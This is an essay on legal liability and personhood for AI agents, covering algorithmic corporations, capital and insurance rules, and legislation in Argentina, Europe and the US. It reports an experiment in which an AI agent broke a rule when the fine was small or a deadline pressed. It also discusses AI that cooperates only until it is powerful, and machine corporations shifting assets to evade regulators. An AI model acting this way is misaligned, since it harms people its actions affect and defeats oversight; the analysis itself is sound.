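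When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed only 34 per cent of the time. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, it again obeyed every time. The model seems to have treated the small fine as a price for breaking the rule. If the chance of an audit were one in ten, the expected fine would be $240, a tenth of the saving. Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, always obeyed, with or without the small fine.

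So some AI agents do respond to penalties, as Arbel and colleagues' argument requires. But an agent that weighs penalties against gains would cause harm whenever it expected to gain more than it would have to pay. Time pressure could also override any such calculation. When the prompt merely mentioned the rule and the small fine, and an employee pleaded a deadline, no model obeyed the rule more than 9 per cent of the time.

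The money at stake in this experiment belonged to the company, not the agent. Okamoto and colleagues therefore show that an agent may take its operator's costs into account even if it owns nothing. If a purchasing agent avoids lying because a lie could cost the manufacturer €2 million, making the manufacturer liable is enough to deter it.

Studies of sanctions on the agents themselves are less encouraging. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, ran a simulated town of Grok agents and found that sanctions did not change the behaviour of the agents that received them, though most of the sanctions fell on one agent that had been instructed to create conflict. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that AI agents, unlike people, did not cooperate more when players could punish one another. In *Law in Silico* (2025), by contrast,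 simulated crime fell as the expected punishment became more severe. But the models were playing human citizens, so they may only have been reproducing what they had learned about people.

A sanction can deter an agent only if it interferes with what the agent is trying to do. An agent looking for conflict may welcome a complaint. Damages would deter a purchasing agent that wanted cheaper parts if the damages came out of its own budget and it expected to be caught.

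The budget would also not really belong to the agent. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the human owner could withdraw everything and close the corporation. They suggest that a sensible owner might instead pay good AI managers a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals, but few owners would want to fund goals they had not chosen. Without such a salary, a manager would protect the money mainly to serve the owner, so ordinary liability for the owner would have much the same effect.

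### Replies to objections

Arbel and colleagues use words like "want" only to describe behaviour, so they reject the obvious objection that their proposal treats software as if it had human desires and fears. A system that changes course when an option becomes more expensive responds to incentives, whether or not it feels anything. This is a good answer, but it makes the proposal depend on experimental evidence that AI agents do respond to incentives.

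Another worry is that an AI system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop cooperating, and that owning property would help it gain that power. They reply that it would seek resources anyway, and that authorities can monitor and confiscate what a registered corporation owns. A lawful way to prosper would also make rebellion less attractive, and other corporations that benefited from the legal order would have reason to defend it. These are reasons for a system to cooperate while it still depends on others, but the objection concerns a system that no longer does.

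Some fear that successful algorithmic corporations would gradually take over the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation might otherwise go to a few technology companies. Humans would still have the vote, so governments could tax the corporations, share the proceeds and keep AI out of critical sectors. This assumes that great wealth would not buy much political influence, although it often does now.

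*Law at the Speed of AI* reports the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's argument that such entities would let algorithms escape effective regulation. The entities might, for instance, register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require registration for access to American markets and computing power. This requirement could constrain a corporation that needs American customers, but not one used only to steal from them.

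### Agents without owners

The algorithmic corporation always starts with a human owner, but Leibo and colleagues worry most about agents that no longer have an owner or whose owner could never be found. They consider requiring every AI agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, but reject this as insufficient. A sponsor may die or hide behind shell companies, and one who can be found may deny having controlled or foreseen what the agent did.

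"A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood" describes personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations". An entity is addressable if others can identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences. A company's registered name and office help make it addressable. An AI agent could have a registered title, without which it could not lawfully do business. A court could then seize the title along with the agent's money, much as it can arrest a ship.

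This approach requires fewer assumptions than the algorithmic corporation. Leibo and colleagues list deterrence as one function of sanctions, but a sanction can also take a faulty agent out of operation or prompt someone to correct its behaviour. Cancelling a title can stop an agent even if it has no stable goals and no concern for money. If the agent has funds, seizing them compensates the victim even if the loss doesn't influence other agents.

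The main difficulty is that a sanctioned agent might copy itself and return under a new name. People find it hard to replace their bodies and relationships, an obstacle that Leibo and colleagues call "identity friction". The law would have to create this friction artificially for AI agents. Leibo and colleagues outline two ways to do this. An individualist system would give each agent a permanent identifier and perhaps require a deposit, which the agent would forfeit for misconduct. A relational system would identify an agent by its position among others, such as who supervises it and which organisation it belongs to. A new copy could not operate until a supervisor and an organisation had accepted it, and they could face sanctions themselves if it caused harm.

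Both systems rely on the companies that provide the underlying models to check credentials and refuse service to sanctioned agents. Leibo and colleagues assume that these companies are already under control. But someone running a downloaded model on private servers can skip the checks, and an ownerless agent built from open-source code might well do so. Registration would still make it harder for such an agent to open a bank account or find trading partners, but it would do little to stop one that only sends messages.

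### Whether attribution creates identity

If persons are addresses that communication creates, as Luhmann held, the law does not have to discover where one AI agent ends and another begins. The algorithmic corporation fits this account well. Its certificate puts one name on the acts of many AI systems, and the law treats those acts as the corporation's, which is enough to make it a collective actor in Luhmann's sense. The relational system fits even better, because an agent's relationships give it an identity even if it is otherwise interchangeable with every other copy.

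An AI agent still needs a lasting address. The Claude in the home-network story had a name, but nobody could reach it again to complain, question it or collect money. In Luhmann's theory, an actor must be organised well enough for others to keep attributing acts to it. A register and a fund can provide that organisation even if the agent behind them has no mind or stable goals.

Deterrence needs more than attribution, as the twins show. If the law attributed all of Betty's acts to Anna for every legal purpose, Betty would carry on as before. Arbel and colleagues predict that attribution backed by property would eventually bring the agents' goals into line with the legal boundary. If so, attribution would create thick identity as well. But that is a prediction about how AI systems will behave, and Luhmann's theory gives no reason to expect it, because an address can work without a coherent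 entity behind it.

The supplier could manage without thick identity. To recover its €2 million, it needs a name on the message and someone liable under that name who has the money to pay. The corporation's name alone is not enough to find out why the agent lied. For that, the supplier needs records of which instance wrote the message, what instructions that instance had received and who had given it permission to contact other buyers.

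## Who pays when an AI entity has too little money

With a name on the message and a full set of records, the supplier might win its case, but it could collect only what the losing side was able to pay. If the purchasing agent were a legal person with €500,000 of its own, the supplier could prove everything and still be €1.5 million short. The agent's owner would lose only the €500,000, and so would have less reason to prevent another lie. These two effects are the main reason many lawyers oppose legal personality for AI.

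The objection became prominent in 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they caused. Chesterman calls such a payment an empty formality if the machine owns nothing, and cites a 2017 article by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant. It matters a great deal whether a software entity has money, because it can offer its victims little else, whereas a bankrupt person can still apologise or go to prison.

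In *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), the law professor Gerhard Wagner starts from the premise that whether something should be a legal entity depends on what the status would achieve, not on the thing's biology, intelligence or ethics. He thinks the status would shield manufacturers and users from liability, as a company shields its shareholders. Victims would then bear the cost of accidents, which "would destroy any incentives to take care". Teubner shares Wagner's premise but reaches a different conclusion, because the status he has in mind leaves the operator liable for everything.

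Wagner is most concerned about the manufacturer. Every self-driving car in a fleet runs the same software, so users can do little to prevent accidents, and the manufacturer may be the only party that can. Wagner (2019), in *Robot, Inc*, also expects robots to unsettle how the law divides responsibility between those who make and supply products and those who own or use them. A liability shield introduced then could protect the manufacturer, whose care matters most.

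The owner of an entity with some money can still lose that money, so Wagner goes too far in saying that the shield would destroy any incentive. Whether the possible loss is a strong enough incentive depends on a few numbers.

### What the owner stands to lose

Suppose the manufacturer moves its purchasing agent into a separate limited-liability entity, which must pay for any harm the agent does. For €50,000 a year, the manufacturer could add a system that checks the agent's factual claims before they go out. This would reduce the annual chance of the agent telling a lie costing a supplier €2 million from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

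Call the harm H, the chances of harm without and with care p₀ and p₁, the cost of care c, and the entity's assets A. The check reduces the average yearly harm by (p₀ − p₁) × H, which is 4 per cent of €2 million, or €80,000. Society gains €80,000 for €50,000, so the manufacturer ought to buy the check. But the entity cannot pay out more than it has, so a lie costs its owner either H or A, whichever is smaller. An owner who thinks only about money will therefore take care only if

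(p₀ − p₁) × min(H, A) > c.

If the entity holds €500,000, the check saves the owner 4 per cent of that, or €20,000 a year. The check costs €50,000, so the owner will not buy it. It becomes worth buying only when the entity's assets exceed €1.25 million (€50,000 ÷ 0.04).

| Entity's assets | Owner's yearly saving from the check | Does the owner buy it? | Average yearly loss left with suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
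| €50,000 | €2,000 | No | €97,500 |
| €500,000 | €20,000 | No | €75,000 |
| €1.5 million | €60,000 | Yes | €5,000 |
| €2 million | €80,000 | Yes | €0 |

An entity with €1.5 million could not pay a supplier in full, but its owner would take as much care as if it had €2 million. In this example, deterrence requires less money than full compensation.

The owner also decides how much money to put into the entity. With €2 million in it, the owner pays €50,000 a year for the check and an average of €20,000 a year in damages. With €500,000, the owner skips the check and pays an average of €25,000 a year in damages, and with €50,000 only €2,500. If nobody else sets the amount, the owner will choose the smallest fund that the entity's trading partners accept, and the victims of its lies have no say in that choice.

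These figures are based on the entity being strictly liable. If the entity had to pay only when its owner had not bought the check, buying it would remove the owner's whole risk, and €1 million in assets would be enough to make the check worthwhile. A supplier harmed despite the check would then receive nothing.

They also assume that victims always find out who harmed them. If victims traced only half of the agent's lies, the check would save the owner of a fully funded entity €40,000 a year, and no amount of capital would make the check worth buying. Identifying agents therefore matters for deterrence even when the agents have plenty of money.

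Real owners have other reasons to take care. A manufacturer that needs suppliers next year will not want a reputation for lying about them. But concern for reputation offers little protection when the owner is unknown or plans to close the entity after a few months.

### Many small entities and one shared model

A manufacturer could already hide behind an underfunded entity by putting its AI agent in a subsidiary. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI entities would make this problem worse in two ways. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), the first is that they cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business into many of them.

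Suppose the law requires €200,000 of capital for every agent. A single entity with ten agents would hold €2 million and could pay one supplier in full. If the owner puts each agent in its own entity, the total capital is still €2 million, but a supplier can reach only €200,000 of it. The check then saves the owner only €8,000 a year per agent. Zucca finds that even entities of a few units preserve most of the shield. In this example, the owner could put six agents in each entity, with €1.2 million between them, and still have no financial reason to buy the check for any of them.

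The second problem is that many entities may run on the same model, so one defect can make them all cause harm at once. Suppose 1,000 entities each have a 1 per cent chance of causing €2 million of harm in a year. If the harms are independent, there will be about ten a year, and a common fund can cover them with roughly €20 million annually. If they all come from one shared defect, there may be no harm for decades and then €2 billion in a single year. The average annual harm is the same, but pooling the risk no longer helps because every entity needs the money at the same time.

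Preventing such a defect is mainly up to the developer, but Zucca points out that under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm. He compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells claims on them to investors. Once the loans are sold, the lender has less reason to care whether the borrowers repay, so regulators make it keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. A developer similarly passes the risk of its model on to operators and victims, but victims, unlike investors, cannot charge for taking it on.

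In Zucca's analysis, the developer has reason to take the right amount of care only if it must bear nearly all of the loss that operators cannot pay. If an entity with €500,000 causes €2 million of harm, the developer would have to bear nearly all of the remaining €1.5 million, whereas a 5 per cent share of that remainder would be €75,000. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, it would have to bear the full €2 million, presumably because customers cannot pay more for a safer model if they cannot tell which one is safer.

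How much liability this should shift to developers depends on how much of the harm comes from the model. In Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment, some models broke the rule more often than others when given the same prompt, which supports Zucca. But the wording of the prompt, which the operator writes, also made a large difference.

### Companies with software in charge

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue against almost any legal rights for AI and worry particularly about "machine corporations", companies run entirely by AI. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, describes one example, a Delaware proposal for an entity run by an AI agent. As part of a supervised trial, the entity could own property and be sued. The AI could use the rights of the company it ran without becoming a legal person itself. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) adds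 that American companies can spend money to influence elections, so an AI in charge of one could too.

In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) recounts a scenario from Hoel and Aguirre's paper in which thousands of machine corporations register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets are within reach to sister companies, and sets up new companies to hold them.

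This makes the result worse, because A is the money left when the victim wins, not the money the entity had when it did the harm. An entity might hold €2 million on the day its agent lies and €100,000 on the day of the judgment. If its owner expected this from the start, the check would be worth only €4,000 a year to them. Courts can often reverse transfers that a debtor makes to cheat its creditors, but somebody first has to trace the money and pay for the lawsuit. With assets moving among thousands of companies in several countries, most victims would give up.

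Hoel and Aguirre also argue that a machine corporation can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. The managers of an ordinary company face the same calculation, but they may also go to prison. This difference is important for fraud and other serious crimes, but it matters less for the supplier's claim, since careless managers do not go to prison for a false statement they knew nothing about. People who set up a machine corporation to commit fraud can still be prosecuted for their own part in it if they can be found.

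It would also be hard to prove what the corporation intended. The evidence would be in records of the AI's reasoning, which Hoel and Aguirre think could run to millions or even billions of documents. Some developers are training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read. Hoel and Aguirre would ban unreadable reasoning and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability.

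Their main remedy is to require every company to have at least one identifiable person who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to play this role. Even an honest person who earns €40,000 a year in the role could answer questions and go to prison, but could not pay a supplier €2 million. The requirement would therefore do more for explanation and blame than for compensation.

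Hoel and Aguirre suggest that international standards against money laundering could require banks to refuse accounts to machine corporations. This could help more with the problem of money, because it would make it harder for a group of these corporations to trade or move its assets. As with registration, it would not stop an entity that dealt only in cryptocurrency.

### Minimum capital and compulsory insurance

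Supporters of electronic persons anticipated that these entities might not have enough money to pay damages. Wagner describes proposals for manufacturers, users or both to pay into a fund for victims, which would work much like a minimum capital requirement for companies.

To choose the right amount of capital, a regulator would need to know how likely the harm was, how large it would be and what it would cost to prevent. Nobody has reliable figures on these for AI agents, and the right amount depends on them. If the check cost €70,000 instead of €50,000, for instance, it would still be worth buying, but the entity would need more than €1.75 million before its owner bought it. Keeping €1.25 million idle would also cost the owner €62,500 a year if the money could earn 5 per cent elsewhere, which is more than the check itself. A fund large enough to compensate one victim may also have nothing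 left for a second.

Wagner considers compulsory insurance more efficient. An insurer that covered the full €2 million would expect to pay out €100,000 a year without the check and €20,000 with it. If its premiums reflected this, buying the check would save the owner €80,000 a year in premiums, which is what the check is worth to society. Insurance would then compensate the supplier and give the owner the right incentive without locking up €2 million.

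It has to be compulsory, because the owner of a poor entity would not choose it. Going without the check and insurance costs an owner with €500,000 in the entity an average of €25,000 a year, while buying both costs at least €70,000.

The insurer also has to know whether the owner takes care. If it cannot tell, it will charge careful and careless owners the same premium, and taking care will not save the owner any money on insurance. Insurers have much less experience with AI purchasing agents than with drivers and cars, and an agent's behaviour may change whenever the developer updates the model. At first, insurers may therefore compensate victims well but do little to prevent harm.

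Wagner considers even compulsory insurance insufficient, since the people behind the robot would still be protected from any loss above the insured amount. The limit could also remove the incentive to run the check. If the policy covered only €1 million and the entity had nothing else, the check would save €40,000 in premiums, and the owner would again leave it out. Wagner accepts that there may be reasons to limit the liability of manufacturers and users, but he wants legislators to discuss such a limit openly and impose it directly, instead of hiding it in the idea of an electronic person. This seems right. Treaties already let shipowners limit their liability without treating the ship as the debtor.

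Shared defects are harder to insure. An insurer with 1,000 policies on agents that use the same model might face €2 billion in claims at once. Regulators commonly require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If a shared defect is likely to cause such losses once in 250 years, an insurer can meet the standard without holding any capital for it. Halving the risk to once in 500 years would not reduce the required capital. Zucca therefore thinks such rules can provide almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures. He would judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether they keep firms solvent.

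### Reaching the owners

If the entity cannot pay, a court could disregard its separate legal personality and make its owners pay. Courts do this to companies only in exceptional cases. In England, Lord Sumption's leading judgment in *Prest v Petrodel* (2013) limits the power to cases where someone uses a company to evade an existing obligation. An owner who gives an AI entity too little money before it has harmed anyone is not evading an existing obligation.

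An occasional exception does little to deter owners anyway. Suppose a wealthy owner keeps €500,000 in the entity, and a court might make the owner pay the other €1.5 million. The owner will buy the check only if the chance of having to pay is above 50%.

Courts may be even more reluctant to make others pay a legal person's debts when that person is of a new kind. The International Tin Council, an organisation of states that tried to support the world price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 with large debts. British legislation had given it the legal capacities of a company without specifying whether its members were liable for its debts. The creditors sued the member states, and in 1989 the House of Lords ruled that they did not have to pay. A statute that creates AI entities would need to settle in advance whether anyone else is liable for their debts.

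Zucca proposes adding together the liability of all entities under common control. If one owner has ten entities with €200,000 each, a supplier harmed by any of them could claim from all ten and recover the full €2 million, without having to show that the owner had acted dishonestly. This is a better answer to splitting assets across entities than asking courts to make exceptions, but it depends on knowing who controls each entity. The public register that Arbel and colleagues propose for their algorithmic corporation would help, if owners reported truthfully. If an agent has no owner, there is no one behind the entity to identify.

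### Keeping the developer and operator liable

A legislature could also give AI entities legal personality without limited liability, or limit their liability only towards those who choose to deal with them. If the manufacturer had to pay whatever the entity could not, A in the formula would include the manufacturer's assets. The check would then be worth €80,000 to the manufacturer as well as to society.

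A rule that the developer and operator "remain liable" needs to specify what they are liable for. If they are liable only for their own negligence, a careful manufacturer owes the supplier nothing, and the supplier can recover at most the entity's €500,000. To pay the supplier in full, the law would have to make the manufacturer liable for the entity's debts whether or not it was careless. Chesterman would not create the new legal person and would instead require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for potential harms.

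Wagner objects to putting strict liability on users because the manufacturers, who control the safety features, would no longer bear the cost of accidents. Letting users recover the money from manufacturers afterwards would waste a great deal on administration. This is convincing for a product that users cannot modify, such as a self-driving car. But the operator of an AI agent has far more influence, since it sets the agent's goal, writes the instructions and decides whom the agent may contact. A sensible division would make the operator pay the victim, then let it recover the money from the developer when the fault lay in the model. Developers would then need capital too, as Zucca recommends, because one defect could bring claims from thousands of operators in the same month. A volunteer who published a model for free would not have that capital, so operators would have to insure against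 being unable to recover their money.

Wagner makes one exception to his case against electronic persons. If users assemble a robot from separately sold hardware and software, or can alter its safety features, a victim should not have to find out which component caused the accident. The electronic person could then be the victim's single point of contact. Its insurer would pay the victim and then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

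In 2018 this was an exception, but it describes many AI agents today. A single purchasing agent may combine one company's model, another's software for running it, several outside services and the manufacturer's own instructions. Wagner's reasoning therefore now gives some support to an entity that he mostly opposed. But it supports the single point of contact more than the legal personality, and Britain's insurance rule for self-driving cars already provides such a contact without making the car a person.

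### Which proposals the objection affects

An AI agent that is only a tool has no separate fund, so the objection does not apply. The supplier's difficulty in that case is finding a rule that makes anyone liable.

The objection also has little force against Teubner's first regime, under which the agent can commit a wrong but the operator pays. The manufacturer would owe the whole €2 million and would therefore buy the check. An operator may itself be poor, whether it is a private user or a subsidiary set up for the purpose. Compulsory insurance and Zucca's rule on common control would help here as they would with AI entities.

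Under Beckers and Teubner's scheme, when people and software act as an association, the members pay, so the victim can reach their assets. If the association itself held the rights and duties, as Teubner once suggested, its creditors might find that it had no money. The industry fund for interconnected algorithms can afford to pay victims, but it gives each firm too little reason to prevent harm. A firm that contributes a tenth of the money gets back only a tenth of what it saves the fund. It gains only €8,000 from a safety check that prevents €80,000 of harm, so it will not buy the check if it costs more than that.

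The objection is strongest against a juristic person that pays from its own assets and shields its owners from liability, as the algorithmic corporation does by default. Even then, its force depends largely on what the victim could have claimed without that entity. If the supplier would otherwise recover nothing, an entity with €500,000 is an improvement, and a €20,000 incentive to take care is better than none. But under present law the supplier has a promising claim in defamation if a court treats the message as the manufacturer's own statement. Once the agent is a separate person, the manufacturer can argue that the statement was the agent's. If the court agrees, the supplier loses a possible €2 million from the manufacturer and can recover at most €500,000 from the agent.

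## Laws that grant or refuse AI systems legal status

No legislature has yet created the kind of legal person Wagner opposes, an AI system that owns assets and pays for the harm it does. The European Parliament came closest to asking for one but later changed its mind. Since then, Argentina and Delaware have worked on companies that AI agents would run, while several American states have banned AI personhood.

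### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots. In paragraph 59, it asked the European Commission to study several ways of paying for the damage robots cause. Manufacturers or owners might have to buy insurance or pay into a compensation fund, and the law might limit the liability of those who contributed. A public register would link each robot to its fund. In paragraph 59(f), Parliament also asked the Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

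The robot would then have been a juristic person that paid from its own fund. The resolution did not settle who would pay if the fund ran out. It also had no legal force, because the Parliament can only ask the Commission to propose legislation.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against paragraph 59(f). They wrote that the proposal overestimated what robots could do and wrongly assumed that nobody could prove liability for damage caused by robots. They also rejected three existing models for the new status. They argued that treating robots as legal persons in the same way as human beings would give them human rights, such as a right to dignity or to pay. They rejected the company as a model because human beings represent and direct it. They rejected the trust, in which someone manages property for another's benefit, because it also ultimately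 needs a human trustee.

The letter's technical objection is less convincing now, since AI agents regularly do things that nobody told them to do. The objection about companies is essentially Chesterman's. The human rights objection is the weakest, because paragraph 59(f) concerned only paying for damage, and a legislature can create a duty to pay without granting a right to dignity. The letter also omits partial legal capacity, which Teubner proposed the same year.

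The Commission never proposed electronic persons. An expert group it had set up concluded in 2019 that AI systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons and organisations could be held responsible for harm the systems caused. The Parliament agreed in an October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, reasoning that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system.

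The 2020 resolution included a draft regulation that treated AI systems as tools and made their operators liable for the harm they caused. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain economic losses, and would have had to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would have been liable unless they proved that they had taken due care. Neither group could have avoided liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. The draft also counted a developer as an operator if it kept some control over the system's risks, for instance by continuing to supply data and support.

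The supplier would probably have gained little, because a purchasing agent was unlikely to appear on the list of high-risk systems, and the manufacturer could therefore have avoided liability by proving that it had taken care. In 2022 the Commission took a different approach in a proposed liability directive, which it later withdrew.

### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

Argentine law does not currently allow a company without people behind it, as El Cronista explains. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 companies act. The law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* describes two changes that concern AI. Companies could do business through AI agents without employees, provided they put "Automated" in their names. The bill would also create a type of company based on the decentralised autonomous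 organisation, or DAO. In a DAO, members hold digital tokens instead of shares, and software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, carries out its decisions.

The new type of company, which the press calls a "non-human corporation", would need several humans. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that human shareholders would be optional, but a human representative would have to bind the company whenever an act required a person's signature. Article 260 of the bill requires the company's administrators to be humans named in the public register. The founder, called the promoter, signs the founding document, which must explain how the software will ensure that only identified members can acquire tokens.

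Stanciuc describes the promoter as liable without limit for the company's obligations at formation. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because the liability soon ends. If a promoter rents servers for €20,000 before registration, the promoter owes that money personally until the company is properly registered and takes over the debt. If the company's AI agent deceives someone a year later, the promoter owes the victim nothing merely for having founded the company.

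The company pays from its own assets for harm, including harm that its software causes. An administrator is also liable for deliberate wrongdoing, for abusing the position, and for breaking the law, the company's rules or its instructions. A careful administrator would therefore owe nothing, and a victim could then collect no more than the company held.

The bill does more to ensure explanation than compensation. The company would have to keep records that let others reconstruct its finances at any date. The authorities could ask how its technology works, but would need a court order to see trade secrets. The AI system itself would not become a legal person, because the rights and duties would belong to the company.

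Milei defends the bill by comparing it with the Industrial Revolution, in which he thinks limited liability played a key part. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, he also cites *Sarcuni v bZx DAO*, an American case about a hacked cryptocurrency organisation. Users who lost money sued holders of its governance tokens. In 2023 a federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that these holders were partners, which would make each personally liable for the organisation's debts.

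The case partly supports Milei's argument, since few people would join a DAO if they could lose their homes for holding a few tokens. But in a case like *Sarcuni*, limited liability would move the loss from the token holders to the users whose money was stolen.

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). He may be right, but even a company that rarely causes harm needs money to pay for the harm it does cause. Senators and others also raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

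The Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*, the Senate's account of a hearing on 11 August, includes arguments for and against the bill. The company lawyer Ricardo Nissen agreed that the old act needed changing but said this bill would only limit business owners' liability. The head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit responded to the concern about laundering by saying that the bill kept and strengthened existing safeguards. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, warned that Argentine founders were leaving because places like Delaware had more suitable laws.

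Senator Daniel Bensusán, the vice-president of the committee examining the bill, objected that nobody would answer for harm done by an AI company (La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026)). This overstates the bill's effect, because the company's assets would be available to pay for harm and its administrators would answer for their own misconduct. But the objection is nearly true of a company with few assets and a careful administrator. The legal newspaper Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) raises the further problem of how to attribute intentions to a company with no human operators and prove what it did. The requirement for human administrators gives a court someone to question, but the administrators may know no more about a particular message than the manufacturer's managers did.

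The committee took up the bill again on 19 August (La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026)). In late September, Milei again promised limited liability for AI companies, at the United Nations and to business groups in New York (El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026)). The bill does not appear to have passed either house by early December 2026.

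### A rival bill with a responsible human

A competing bill in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also give automated companies full legal personality and limited liability. Each company would have to name a person living in Argentina who is responsible for the lawful operation of its AI system. If the post stayed empty for more than thirty days, the administrators and owners who tolerated the vacancy would become personally liable for debts that arose during it.

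Companies above a certain size or level of risk would need insurance against harm to others. They would all have to keep records from which a court could reconstruct important automated decisions. If a DAO operated anonymously, the people who really controlled it or profited from it would be liable without limit.

This bill treats victims much better than the government's does, but its treatment of the responsible person is unclear. If a company registers its critical AI systems, that person is presumed to have taken care, which suggests that a careful person would not have to pay. The supplier would then depend on the insurance. Smaller businesses are exempt from the insurance requirement, although an AI agent at a tiny company can send a false warning to as many buyers as one at a large company. It would be safer to base the requirement on what an agent can do than on the size of the company.

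Argentine legislators could also address liability outside company law. Another bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley de Responsabilidad Civil por Daños de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, would set rules on compensation for harm caused by AI systems, whoever uses them.

### Delaware and the company without members

Delaware, where a large share of American companies are registered, has moved more cautiously. In 2025 its legislature asked the state's AI commission to design a supervised trial for new uses of AI agents in business. Hoel and Aguirre report that the state is now exploring a single-owner entity, similar to a limited liability company (LLC), that an AI agent would run entirely. As in Argentina, the legal person would be the entity, not the AI agent. If the usual LLC rules applied, the entity would pay for harm and its owner would have limited liability.

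The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already allows something more radical, a company with no human members at all. The method has four steps:

1. A person sets up an LLC as its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, under which the company must do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers money or other property to the company.
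4. The person resigns, leaving the company without members but still bound by the agreement.

The software would control a company that owns property, though it would own nothing in its own name. Through the company, it could for most practical purposes buy, sell, sue and be sued.

Under a model act followed by many states, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replies that an operating agreement can override this rule, because the act does not list it among the rules an agreement cannot change. A founder could also set up two companies that own each other, so that neither ever lacks a member. The lawyer Matthew Scherer doubts that courts would accept this reading, since the legislators who passed these statutes were not trying to create companies without people. A judge would probably agree with Scherer, but would have to find a reason in the text of the statute,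 and someone would first have to bring a case.

A memberless company would be worse for victims than Delaware's single-owner entity. It would pay claims from its remaining assets, and if it had been deliberately underfunded, a court would have no owner to hold liable. The founder might still be liable for setting it up carelessly. If the founder had been careful, or had died, the victim could claim only from the company.

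### American states that forbid AI personhood

Hoel and Aguirre count at least four American states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 statute says that AI, environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Utah's 2024 statute forbids government bodies to "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, bodies of water, land, plants and weather, among other things. Judging by these lists, legislators were at least as worried about rights for rivers and animals as about software. North Dakota instead excluded AI from the general definition of "person" in its laws in 2023.

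The bans leave AI systems as tools and do not establish who pays for harm, so a victim still has to rely on the ordinary law of negligence, defective products or defamation. In the supplier case, a ban would stop the manufacturer from arguing that its agent was a separate person who should pay instead, but it would not make a careful manufacturer liable.

A ban on AI personhood may also block partial legal capacity, depending on what "personhood" means. If a legal person is anything that can hold a right or a duty, an AI agent with a single duty is a person, and the bans exclude it. If personhood requires a larger bundle of rights and duties, as Kurki argues, an agent that could only breach a duty on its operator's behalf might fall outside the bans. A cautious judge would probably choose the first reading. Utah's ban on recognising personhood would be a particular problem for Beckers and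 Teubner, who hope courts will recognise partial capacity without waiting for legislation.

But the bans block much less of what partial capacity is meant to achieve. Software in these states can still form binding contracts under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. A legislature could make operators liable for their agents' conduct, as employers are for their employees', without granting the agents personhood. It could also repeal or override its own ban, since an ordinary statute does not bind future legislatures.

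Companies run by AI are a bigger loophole. If an AI agent manages an LLC in Utah, the state has recognised the LLC, not the agent, as a legal person. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would address this loophole by forbidding AI systems to own property or to serve as a company's director, officer or manager. It would also make the owner or user of an AI system responsible for the harm the system causes, which the existing bans do not do. Its prohibition on AI managers would rule out both the Delaware entity and the algorithmic corporation.

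### The Law Commission's open question

The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper neither recommends nor rules out legal personality for AI in England and Wales. It calls the idea potentially radical and suggests that current AI systems may not be advanced enough to justify it. But the Commission expects the question to become more pressing as the systems improve, and wants people to discuss it before then.

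It considers the argument that separate personality could encourage innovation by protecting developers from some liability. Opponents worry about this same protection, which they see as a shield. It might be worth having if fear of lawsuits were keeping useful and reasonably safe systems off the market. But if the law already spares careful developers from liability, as it does in the supplier case, the extra protection would mainly help careless ones and would not be worth having.

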